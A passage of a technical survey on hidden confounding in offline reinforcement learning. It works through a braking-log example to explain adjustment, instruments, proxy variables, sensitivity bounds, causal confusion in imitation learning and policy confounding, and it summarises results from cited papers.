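Confounding is likely when human experts made the decisions. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, note that a driver may see more of the road than the car's sensors do, judge from the weather that the road is slippery, or hear a traffic report on the radio. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

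Data collected by robots can also have hidden confounders. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes robots that collect data in a controlled setting with better sensors than the deployed robot will have. Any sensor reading that influenced the recorded actions can be a confounder if the deployed robot doesn't have it.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou regard some hidden confounding as normal in data from everyday practice, but they expect richer records to limit it. Weak confounding can distort estimates without changing which action looks better. Suppose drivers braked hard on 55% of icy roads and 45% of dry ones. The log would then show crash rates of 19.1% for light braking and about 11.5% for hard braking. Both figures are slightly off, but hard braking still correctly looks safer. If drivers still braked hard half the time overall,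 light braking would look safer only if they braked hard on more than about 68% of icy roads.

A demonstrator's skill does not make its log safer to learn from. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a robot walking down a hallway. When the robot is unsteady, it needs either a small or a big step to recover, at random, and the log doesn't record which. One demonstrator always takes the step that is needed, and another always takes the wrong one. For a policy that cannot sense the right step, the unsteady state is worth 5.0 and the steady state 5.5. Ordinary value estimates from the skilled demonstrator's log are 10 for both states, because every step it took worked. Estimates from the clumsy demonstrator's log are −23 for the unsteady state and −42 for the steady one, which wrongly ranks the steady state as worse.

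The same paper includes a simulated maze with lava and strong winds. One demonstrator takes a short route past the lava, but moves only when there is no wind. The log omits the wind, so the dangerous route looks safe. The researchers used value estimates from such logs to guide a program learning by trial and error. The estimates kept steering the program toward the dangerous route, and it took longer to learn the safe one.

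### Conditions that the logger could not see either

A hidden condition can also cause problems without confounding. If the drivers could not see the ice, their braking would not depend on it, and the crash rates in the log, 21% and 10.5%, would be correct for a single occasion.

But if the ice lasts for the whole trip, earlier events give evidence about the road. A car that has braked lightly once without crashing has a 62% chance of being on a dry road, so its risk on the next occasion is about 16%, not 21%. This is a problem of *partial observation*, because the recorded state leaves out something that matters later. A policy can reduce the problem by remembering earlier events. Memory would not help if the ice came and went independently from one occasion to the next, because earlier events would then give no evidence about it.

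Juliani and colleagues tested whether memory helps simulated robots that learn by trial with some sensor readings removed. There was no logger, so there was no confounding. A two-legged running robot missing the reading for one body angle scored 2,013 without memory and 7,957 with it. But a four-legged robot missing the reading for its forward speed scored 3,084 without memory and only 994 with it, so a program with memory doesn't always learn to use it.

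Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove that partial observation alone can make fitted Q-evaluation badly wrong. This standard form of off-policy evaluation fits the recursion for $Q$ backwards through the log. In their example, the logger ignores the hidden condition, the log is unlimited, and the new policy is never more than twice as likely as the logger to take any action. The true value of the new policy grows in proportion to the number of decisions $H$, while the estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of $H$.

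To study confounding on its own, Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden condition is drawn anew at each step and depends only on the current recorded state. The recorded states then form an ordinary Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are the "do" probabilities, so the extra factor is the only source of bias. Checking whether earlier records improve predictions, as for compliance, can show that this assumption fails, but it cannot detect the confounding itself. If ice arises independently on each occasion, the drivers' log passes this check and still makes the wrong action look better.

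### How the error grows over several decisions

Suppose a car brakes lightly ten times on a trip, with an independent chance of ice each time. The estimated chance of avoiding a crash each time, based on the log, is 94.2%, but the true chance is 79%. Over the whole trip, the estimated chance is $0.942^{10}$, or 55%, and the true chance is $0.79^{10}$, or 9.5%. The gap grows from about 15 percentage points to about 45.

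Kausik and colleagues bound this growth for processes in which the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the hidden condition is drawn afresh each time. They assume that the condition changes the odds of any logged action by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ and unlimited data, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$. The bound is quadratic in $H$ because the transition probabilities at each step are off by roughly $\varepsilon$ and the rest of the sequence is worth up to $H$, so each of the $H$ steps can add an error of about $\varepsilon H$.

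They also construct two environments whose logs have the same distribution, although the value of a new policy differs between them by $2\varepsilon H$. Here $H$ is the number of decisions, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the hidden condition moves the logger's choice from even odds. In the first environment, the logger takes one action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ under one condition and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ under the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, the values differ by 20 out of a possible 100, so any method that gives a single estimate from the log must be wrong by at least 10 in one of the two environments.

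A model that predicts the next recorded state well can still be badly wrong further ahead. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, simulated nine hours of treatment in which the doctor knew whether a patient was high-risk but the log did not show it. A model trained on the log in the usual way matched the records well over one step, but over several steps its predictions quickly drifted from the true course of the illness. The effect on decisions was small, and the policy from a corrected model collected only about 1.4% more reward. As with the weaker confounding on the icy roads, wrong predictions do less damage if the better action still ranks first.

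### Standard methods on confounded records

Zhu and colleagues ran a fully offline test with a simulated pendulum ride, in which a rider tries to swing the pendulum upright. Bored or frightened riders often choose irrational actions, and the ride gives extra reward to encourage riders who look unhappy. The log omits the rider's mood, so irrational actions seem to cause the extra reward.

The researchers varied how often riders in a bad mood acted irrationally. In one setting, conservative Q-learning scored −236.3 when these riders acted irrationally 70% of the time and −552.5 when they did so 90% of the time. Its score fell in all eight such comparisons. A version that reweighted the records to remove the confounding scored 114.4 and 59.1 in the same setting, and it beat the ordinary method in all sixteen settings. More irrational riding also produces poorer data, which may be why the reweighted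 version's score fell too. But both versions learned from the same logs, so poor data cannot explain the gap between them. The reweighting required knowledge of how the variables affect one another and a record of the action the machine actually carried out, which many real logs omit.

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recorded a strong program playing twelve Atari games, then trained learners on the recordings with parts of the screen hidden. In the table-tennis game Pong, the strong program tends to hit the ball to the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner, so when the opponent is hidden, shots to the centre look better than they are.

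Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and the strong program gets 1. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates $Q$ with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate, averaged 0.10 over the twelve games, and a version with memory averaged 0.09. A version that assumes the worst about what is missing from the log averaged 1.04. In Pong, where raw scores run from −21 to 21, the deep Q-network scored −20.8 and the version that assumes the worst scored 21.0.

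Factors other than confounding probably contributed to the low scores. A deep Q-network that played the masked games itself had no confounded data, yet it averaged 0.13 after the same million steps. It began to improve only after about three million. The standard learners also did not use pessimism, so they may have overestimated the value of actions that the strong program rarely took.

Juliani and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, on logs of simulated robots. They confounded the logs by removing sensor readings, then estimated the value of each state from what was left. They gave these values as hints to a robot that learned by trial without the same readings. Over eighteen settings, robots with these hints averaged 0.85 times the score of robots without hints, and they did worse in twelve. Hints from a method that allows for hidden confounders raised the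 average to 1.29. Since the robots could still correct themselves by trial, the experiment tests the value estimates, not a policy deployed directly from the log.

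## Correcting for hidden causes, or bounding their effect

The drivers' log is misleading because drivers braked hard mostly on ice and nobody recorded the ice. An analyst can sometimes remove the distortion completely by using extra recorded variables. These may be the hidden cause itself, a step between the action and the outcome, a variable that affects the outcome only by influencing the action, or a pair of rough indicators of the hidden cause. Each correction relies on an assumption that the analyst cannot confirm from the log. Without any of these variables, the analyst can still assume a limit on the strength of the confounding and compute a range of possible values.

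### Exact corrections

*Adjustment* requires data on the hidden cause. If the log had a column for ice, the analyst could compute an action's crash rate on each kind of road and average the rates, weighted by how common each kind is. This is the sum that gives the "do" probabilities, with the hidden condition $u$ now recorded.

Light braking led to 90 crashes in 4,500 records on dry roads (2%) and 200 in 500 on icy roads (40%). Half of the roads are icy, so the average crash rate is 21%. The rates for hard braking are 1% and 20%, which average 10.5%. Both averages equal the true rates.

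Weighting the records gives the same answer. Each record's weight is one divided by the probability that drivers took its action on that kind of road. Drivers braked lightly on 90% of dry roads and 10% of icy ones, so a light-braking record has a weight of 1.11 if the road was dry and 10 if it was icy. The 90 crashes on dry roads then count as 100 and the 200 on icy roads count as 2,000, for a total of 2,100 out of 10,000, or 21%. In a problem with many decisions, the analyst corrects the probabilities of rewards and next states the same way, then runs the usual recursion for $Q$.

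Adjustment assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. If the log omitted tyre wear and drivers with worn tyres braked harder, the adjusted figures would still be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the log.

*Front-door adjustment* needs a recorded step through which the action has its effect. Suppose the log omits the ice but includes the pressure in the brake lines. A hard push on the pedal produces high pressure 90% of the time and a light push 10% of the time, whatever the road. The log would then show these crash rates:

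| Pedal | High pressure | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Hard | 15.8% | 38.5% |

Within a row, the mix of icy and dry roads is the same at both pressures, so the difference between the columns is a real effect of pressure. Drivers used each pedal position half the time, so the column averages, 9.2% and 22.3%, are the crash rates that each pressure would cause on the whole mix of roads. Hard braking gives high pressure 90% of the time, so its crash rate is $0.9 \times 9.2\% + 0.1 \times 22.3\% = 10.5\%$. For light braking, the same sum gives 21%. With $m$ for the intermediate step, the general formula, which is due to Pearl, is

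$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_m P(m \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(a')\,P(y \mid a',m)$$

The formula assumes that the pedal affects crashes only through the pressure, and that ice affects the pressure only through the driver's choice of pedal. Anti-lock brakes violate the second assumption, because they release pressure when the wheels slip.

An *instrument* is a recorded variable that changes how often people take an action, but has no other effect on the outcome and no connection with the hidden cause. Suppose the company fits a random half of its cars with a dashboard reminder to brake hard. The reminder raises the share of hard braking from 10% to 15% on dry roads and from 90% to 95% on icy ones, and the overall crash rate falls from 11.95% to 11.425%. The effect of hard braking is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the action:

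$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z=0]}{P(a \mid z=1)-P(a \mid z=0)} = \frac{-0.525\%}{5\%} = -10.5 \text{ points}$$

This equals the true difference in crash rate between the two actions, although it does not give either rate. Randomising the reminder ensures that it is unrelated to the ice, but it could still affect crashes other than through braking, since a flashing light may distract the driver. The formula also measures the effect only among drivers whom the reminder influences. If the reminder changed behaviour only on dry roads, the formula would give a reduction of 1 point.

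*Proxy variables* are rough indicators of the hidden cause. Suppose the log shows whether the windscreen heater was on and whether a roadside thermometer read below zero, and each is true on 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones. Among the light-braking records with the heater on, the thermometer read below zero in 38.5% and the car crashed in 13.7%. With the heater off, the figures are 21.6% and 3.0%. The crash rate therefore rises by about 0.633 percentage points for each extra point of below-zero readings. In the whole log, the thermometer reads below zero half the time, 28.4 points more than in the light-braking records with the heater off, so the estimated crash rate for light braking is $3.0 + 0.633 \times 28.4$, or 21%.

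In general, the analyst looks for a function $h$ of one proxy, $W$, whose average matches the average outcome at every value of the other proxy, $z$. Averaging this *bridge function* over the whole log gives the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(W,a) \mid z,a] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid z,a] \ \text{ for every } z, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a)] = \mathbb{E}[h(W,a)]$$

The heater must not affect crashes, and neither the heater nor the braking may affect the thermometer. Both proxies must also carry enough information about the ice. If heater use were unrelated to ice, the two groups would have the same thermometer readings and the calculation would divide by zero. If the link were weak, it would divide by a small, noisy number. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that this requirement can't be verified and that the estimation problem is statistically hard.

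Proxies can sometimes come from the recorded sequence itself. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use recorded states, actions and rewards as proxies, assuming that certain probability matrices can be inverted. Their method corrects only the rewards. It takes the next-state probabilities straight from the log, so they keep any distortion the hidden condition caused.

### A cap on the confounding

Often the log has no such variable. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, instead assume a cap on how strongly a hidden confounder changed the odds of the logged action. This cap is the *sensitivity parameter*, Γ. Let $e$ be the probability of the logged action given everything that influenced it, and $\tilde e$ its probability given only the recorded state. The assumption is

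$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)} \le \Gamma$$

A Γ of 1 allows no confounding, and larger values allow more, up to an infinite Γ, which sets no limit. In the braking example, the odds of light braking are even overall but 9 to 1 on dry roads and 1 to 9 on icy ones, so the true value of Γ is 9.

An analyst who doesn't know about the ice would give every light-braking record a weight of 2, which is one divided by the overall probability of light braking, one half. Under the cap, a record's correct weight is between $1 + (2-1)/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma(2-1)$. At Γ = 9, these limits are 1.11 and 10, the same weights that corrected the log when the ice was known. The analyst knows the limits but not which records should get which weight.

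The worst case for light braking gives every crash a weight of 10 and every safe trip a weight of 1.11. Because drivers chose both actions equally often, this multiplies the logged odds of a crash by Γ, raising the crash rate from 5.8% to 35.7%. Dividing the odds by Γ gives the best case, 0.7%. For hard braking, the range is from 2.4% to 66.5%. Each range contains the true rate for its action, but the two overlap too much to show which action is safer.

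This simple bound is wider than it has to be. The correct weights of the light-braking records must average exactly 2, while the worst-case weights average only 1.63. Scaling them up to an average of 2, as the simple bound does in effect, pushes the weight of a crash to 12.3, above the cap. A *sharp* bound is the narrowest range that the log and the cap allow. The sharp worst case is a blend of two averages:

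$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid s,a,\ \text{worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma} \text{ of outcomes}\right], \qquad \alpha = \pi_\beta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\Gamma}$$

At Γ = 9, $\alpha$ is 0.556, and the worst tenth of the light-braking records has a crash rate of 58%. The blend is $0.556 \times 5.8\% + 0.444 \times 58\% = 29.0\%$. The table shows how the crash-rate range changes with the cap.

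| Cap | Light, simple | Light, sharp | Hard, simple | Hard, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Γ = 2 | 3.0–11.0% | 4.4–8.7% | 10.0–30.7% | 13.6–27.2% |
| Γ = 9 | 0.7–35.7% | 3.2–29.0% | 2.4–66.5% | 10.1–54.5% |
| None | 0–100% | 2.9–52.9% | 0–100% | 9.1–59.1% |

At Γ = 9, the simple upper limit for hard braking is higher than the sharp limit with no cap. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develop sharp versions of Kallus and Zhou's approach. The second reports that only its own estimator remained robust as confounding increased in its simulations.

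### Improving on a baseline

Kallus and Zhou use the range to decide when to depart from a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as the current standard of care. With $V$ for the average loss and $w$ for the weights, their method chooses

$$\min_\pi \max_{w}\ \left[V_w(\pi) - V_w(\pi_0)\right]$$

The baseline scores zero against itself under any weights, so the method chooses another policy only if it does better than the baseline under every weighting that Γ allows. The learned policy is provably no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ records, if the true confounding stays within the cap and the baseline is among the policies considered. A user can also compute the minimised value, and if it is clearly negative, the learned policy is a real improvement on the baseline.

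Suppose the baseline is always to brake hard. At Γ = 9, a switch to light braking could raise the crash rate by 33 points (35.7% minus 2.4%), so the method rightly keeps the baseline. If the baseline is always to brake lightly, a switch to hard braking could raise it by 66 points, so the method keeps this baseline too, even though hard braking would halve the crash rate. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it only ensures that the policy is no less safe than the baseline.

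Dropping the baseline and choosing the action with the lowest worst-case crash rate would not help. At Γ = 9, that rule picks light braking, which has a worst case of 35.7%, compared with 66.5% for hard braking. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* notes that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is also the one with the best worst-case improvement over the baseline when there is no confounding. Setting Γ too low also causes harm. At Γ = 1.5, the worst case for light braking is 8.5% and the best case for hard braking is 12.8%, so the method would switch from hard to light braking and double the number of crashes.

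Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, which doctors had prescribed to prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, they had so much more that the researchers stopped that part early. Lifestyle is a suspected confounder, because women who chose the therapy may also have exercised more and eaten better.

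The two researchers learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, minus an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits. When the bonus was moderate, policies that assumed no confounding did worse than treating nobody, while for some values of Γ the robust policies did better than treating nobody. With a small bonus, the robust method mostly defaulted to treating nobody. With a large bonus, treatment was good for almost everyone, and the robust method did worse than the method that assumed no confounding because it treated too few women. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the test shows how the method behaves but not whom to treat.

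### Why the range widens with more decisions

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how fast a small bias can grow when the same hidden condition influences every decision. In their example, a hidden coin flip alone decides the reward, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At each step, the logger takes action 1 with odds of $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ to 1 on heads and 1 to $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ on tails, or probabilities of 59% and 41% when Γ = 2. After $T$ steps, a run of all 1s is $\Gamma^{T/2}$ times as likely on heads as on tails. With Γ = 2 and ten steps, the ratio is 32, so 97% of the runs of ten 1s have a reward of 1. Ordinary off-policy evaluation would estimate the value of always taking action 1 at 0.97 and of never taking it at 0.03, although the true value of both is 0.5.

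This Γ limits the ratio between an action's odds under any two hidden conditions, whereas Kallus and Zhou's compares the odds under one hidden condition with the overall odds. In the braking example, the odds of light braking are 9 on dry roads and 1/9 on icy ones, so Γ is 81 by Namkoong and colleagues' definition.

Bounds that allow for confounding in ten decisions would be nearly useless, so Namkoong and colleagues assume that confounding affects only one decision, at a known time. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that decision could be whether to give antibiotics on arrival. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay the antibiotics and also worsen the outcome, while later care mostly follows protocols based on recorded measurements. For patients who received a given treatment, the method uses their actual outcomes. For the others, it estimates a lower limit on the outcome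 under that treatment, using a regression that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates.

They tested this on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, in which the true Γ was 5. The method could confirm that giving antibiotics at the start was better up to an assumed Γ of 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides every outcome by Γ, could no longer support that conclusion at Γ = 1.75. In a second simulator, of speech therapy for autistic children, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse policy higher. The bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain that policy's apparent advantage. Even with a single confounded decision, estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps because too few records matched the new policy.

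Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every decision, but assume that the hidden condition arises anew each time. *Robust fitted Q-iteration* replaces the usual average in the recursion for $Q$ with the sharp worst-case blend. The outcome $Y$ becomes the reward plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state, and the calculation runs backwards through the log. The cut-off for the worst share of outcomes has to be estimated, so they add a correction that reduces the effect of errors in that estimate. Earlier work, such as *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evaluated given policies in problems with few states and did not learn new policies.

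The range still widens with each occasion, because the worst case for one occasion is calculated from the worst case for the next. On a single occasion, the sharp bounds at Γ = 9 put the chance of avoiding a crash with light braking between 71% and 97%. Over ten occasions, the range is 3% to 72%, compared with a true chance of 9.5% and an estimate of 55% from the log. The range widens more slowly for common actions. If the logger took an action 99% of the time, $\alpha$ is at least 0.99 and the worst case hardly differs from the average, since a hidden reason could rarely have led to another choice.

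### The worst case without a cap

The economist Charles Manski's bounds use no Γ at all. When the logger took the action, the analyst uses the recorded outcome, and when the logger did something else, the analyst assumes the worst. Li and colleagues built their Atari learner of 2025, the causal deep Q-network, on this idea. With $r_{\min}$ for the lowest possible reward, a lower limit on an action's value is

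$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\left(\tilde r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right]\right) + \left(1-\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right)\left(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the average logged reward. In training, every recorded step updates the values of all actions. The logged action gets the usual target, and every other action gets the lowest reward plus the value of the worst state in a random sample.

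This learner averaged 1.04 on the twelve masked games, against 0.10 for a standard deep Q-network, and it beat the strong program that made the recordings in seven of them. In Gopher, where the player defends carrots from a gopher, the mask hid the animal's tunnels. The learner waited near the middle of the screen and scored 7,327, against 5,481 for the strong program, which played with the tunnels visible. In Breakout, the learner scored 131 against the strong program's 219. Li and colleagues suggest that the strong program relied on irrelevant details of the screen, which the masks removed.

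These scores are not evidence that the rule can identify the better action in a confounded log. On the braking log, it would choose light braking, whose worst-case crash rate is 52.9%, over hard braking, whose worst-case rate is 59.1%. The rule favours actions that the logger took often. In the Atari games the logger was an expert, so its frequent actions were mostly good. Conservative Q-learning, which also favours frequent actions, was not in the comparison. The learner also requested new recordings from the strong program throughout its million training steps, so it was not working from a fixed log.

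Without a cap, more records from the same drivers would not narrow the range, but records from drivers with different habits can. Suppose a second fleet brakes lightly on every dry road and on 80% of icy ones. Its log alone puts the crash rate of light braking between 17% and 27%. Li and colleagues apply this to hints for robots by computing upper limits from several demonstrators' logs and keeping the lowest. Juliani and colleagues extended the limits to continuous movements, where any exact action has probability zero. They had to replace the frequencies with fitted bell curves and the best possible state with the best nearby one, so the proof does not fully cover the program they tested.

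### Records from other places

A log may also come from a different environment than the one where the policy will be used. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* separates two cases. If only the mix of situations differs, the best action in each situation stays the same, although the log may contain too few of the situations that are common in the new environment. If the same action in the same recorded situation has different results in the new environment, the best policy may change.

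Several sources can then supply different parts of the answer. Suppose the company will operate in a region where one road in five is icy. A log from the mountains that records ice gives the crash rate for each action on each kind of road, and a weather survey gives the local share of icy roads. Together they predict a crash rate of 9.6% for light braking and 4.8% for hard braking, although neither source could do so alone. The paper writes this as

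$$\mathbb{E}^{*}[Y \mid x,a] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}^{(1)}[Y \mid x,a,w]\;P^{(2)}(w \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the recorded situation, $w$ is the extra observation (here the ice), the star marks the new place and the numbers mark the two sources.

When the logs also have hidden confounders, the method combines this with instruments and proxy variables and solves for bridge functions across the sources. It then applies pessimism by choosing the policy with the best worst case over all the bridge functions that fit the data about equally well. For a single decision, under simplifying assumptions, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. The version for many decisions assumes linear value functions and Gaussian noise in the transitions.

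The analyst has to state in advance which mechanisms the places share. If cars in the new region have better tyres, the mountain crash rates do not apply there, and neither source would show the difference. Logs from many hospitals therefore still require causal assumptions, but the analyst can make a weaker one for each hospital.

### Where Γ comes from

The main objection to the bounds is that Γ can't be estimated from logged data, however much there is. The ice-free region where hard braking makes cars skid would produce the same log as the icy roads, but its Γ would be 1. The analyst therefore has to choose Γ, and a small value gives a narrow range with little protection against hidden causes, while a large value gives a range too wide to be informative.

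To calibrate Γ, the analyst can hide one recorded variable at a time and measure how much this changes the estimated odds of the action. In the hormone study, the odds changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, except when the hidden variable was highly predictive, such as age. Kallus and Zhou argue that if no missing variable is as informative as age, a policy should be safe for Γ up to about 1.2. They also plot the worst-case performance of policies when the true Γ differs from the one used in training. A policy trained with 1.05 could do much worse than the baseline if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy trained with 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker.

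Calibration assumes that the missing variable is no stronger than the recorded ones. A braking log might include the speed, the hour and the driver's age, none of which changes the odds of hard braking much, but omit ice, which changes the odds ninefold. Experts often act on what they can see at the time, and records tend to omit this information.

Another reply is to report the Γ at which a conclusion stops holding, so that nobody has to choose a value first. In the braking example, the simple ranges for light and hard braking begin to overlap at a Γ of about 1.9, and the sharp ranges at about 3.1. The company then has to judge whether something missing from the log could have tripled the odds of hard braking. Winter road conditions could, so the apparent advantage of light braking is not safe to act on. For the sepsis simulator, where the value is 5.6, the doctors who decide on antibiotics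 would make the same judgment. Their answer depends on which definition of Γ the analyst used, because the same hidden cause can have a value of 9 under one and 81 under the other.

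## Features that accompany success without causing it

If a braking log had a column for ice, an analyst could adjust for it and recover the true crash rates, but a policy trained on the same log might still go wrong. Suppose the log also records whether the wipers were on, and drivers used them on nearly every icy road and hardly ever on dry ones. Training a neural network on both columns favours whatever predicts the recorded outcomes. The network may learn that light braking is safe whenever the wipers are off, and then brake too lightly on a frozen road under a clear sky.

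*Causal confusion* occurs when the learner relies on a feature that accompanies good outcomes without causing them. It differs from hidden confounding, where the confounder is missing from the log, because the log contains the necessary information but the learner uses the wrong part of it.

### More information, worse driving

Early work on the problem concerned *imitation learning*, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions and ignores rewards. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recorded braking well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard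 drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only once the car is braking.

The correlation arises because the previous moment influences both what the driver sees and what the driver does now. Braking lasts for many frames, so a brake light switched on by braking in the last frame predicts braking in this frame well. Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake once in every 50 frames. A network that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time on the recordings, but on the road it would never start to brake. A robust policy has to match what the expert would do if somebody set the light by hand, $P(a \mid do(\text{light}))$, and the expert would ignore the light.

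De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the fault in five tasks: a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the input, for example as a small number printed on the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and every policy predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the held-out actions better but played worse.

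They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a simulation based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past path had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that did not, measured by perplexity (0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely between runs.

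Their remedy starts by training one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it represents a policy for every subset, or about a million policies for 20 inputs. They then look for the right subset, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree, or by running some of the policies and recording which subsets earn the most reward. Neither option is possible with only a fixed log.

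*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common special case. It assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, and trains the network to remove information about that action from its internal representation. Training needs no contact with the environment, but the designer has to know the misleading feature in advance. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead choose the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert. A team working from an old log can't vary the starting states.

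### Correlations that habits create

A misleading feature can also come from the regularity of the behaviour, rather than from the equipment as the dashboard light did. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and illustrate it with a small maze. A program sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 point for the right goal, and loses 1 for the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the program can remember it.

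The shortest route to each goal runs along a different side of the maze. Once the program always takes these routes, its position reveals the signal's colour, so it can forget the signal without making a mistake. Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that made the program slide from one side to the other. After sliding, the program could no longer choose the correct goal.

Their definition compares two rewards. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the program uses, here its position. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

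$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probability of the next state. When the program arrives at the green goal by habit, the reward is always +1. If somebody placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. Despite the name, policy confounding involves no unrecorded factor. The signal was available, and the habit made it redundant.

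Experiments in three small simulated worlds compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's latest attempts, with a deep Q-network, which learns from a store of past experience. PPO did well in the altered worlds at first, then got worse as it settled into a routine. The deep Q-network kept performing optimally when its store held 100,000 experiences, but with only the latest 10,000, its performance in the altered maze declined. Making 10% of its actions random prevented this decline without enlarging the store. Randomly disturbing 20% of PPO's actions also helped in the maze, but noise was not enough in a world where the program had to fetch a key before opening a door.

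These programs learned by trial, but the results bear on offline learning because a log is a fixed store of experience. A log produced by one consistent expert resembles the small store. But an offline learner inherits the habits of the behaviour policy, whereas Suau's programs formed their own. *Breaking Habits* (2025) makes the same distinction between policy confounding and earlier work on imitation, in which the learner does not help create the correlation.

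If a pump wearer always eats lunch at noon and takes extra insulin then, a policy can predict those doses from the clock alone, even though the log also records the meal. A policy that does so will give insulin without food on a day when lunch is late, which can push glucose dangerously low. A log from a wearer with irregular habits would look messier but be safer to learn from in this respect.

### Showing the exceptions more often

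Real logs often contain a few exceptions, such as one late lunch in fifty. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner can make better use of these exceptions. All their learners took images as input and used conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method that penalises departures from past practice.

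In the first task, a car on a grid had to pass a traffic light, usually behind other vehicles. A yellow tile in the corner of the image lit up whenever the vehicle in front was stationary, like a brake light. Stopping when the tile was lit and moving otherwise was the right choice in 98% of the records. The researchers also tested the policies on the exceptions, such as a red light with no vehicle in front.

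Ordinary training draws records uniformly at random. Conservative Q-learning trained this way reached the same solution with the tile in the images as without it, but took four times as many training steps. The traffic light was always visible, so a rule based on the light could fit every record, while a rule based on the tile was wrong on 2% of them. Once the learner had fitted the common cases, most of the remaining error came from that 2%.

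The alternative, *active sampling*, draws informative records more often. Gupta and colleagues trained several networks on the same records and scored each record by how much the networks disagreed:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}_i\left[Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)\right]$$

Here $Q_i$ is the estimate from network $i$, and $V_i(s)$ is its weighted average over the actions in state $s$. Subtracting the average removes constant differences between networks, which don't affect how they rank the actions. The chance of drawing a record is proportional to its score. After one pass through the data, the records in which a car moved forward despite a yellow tile were around the 98th percentile of disagreement. With this sampling, the learner did about as well with the tile as ordinary training did without it.

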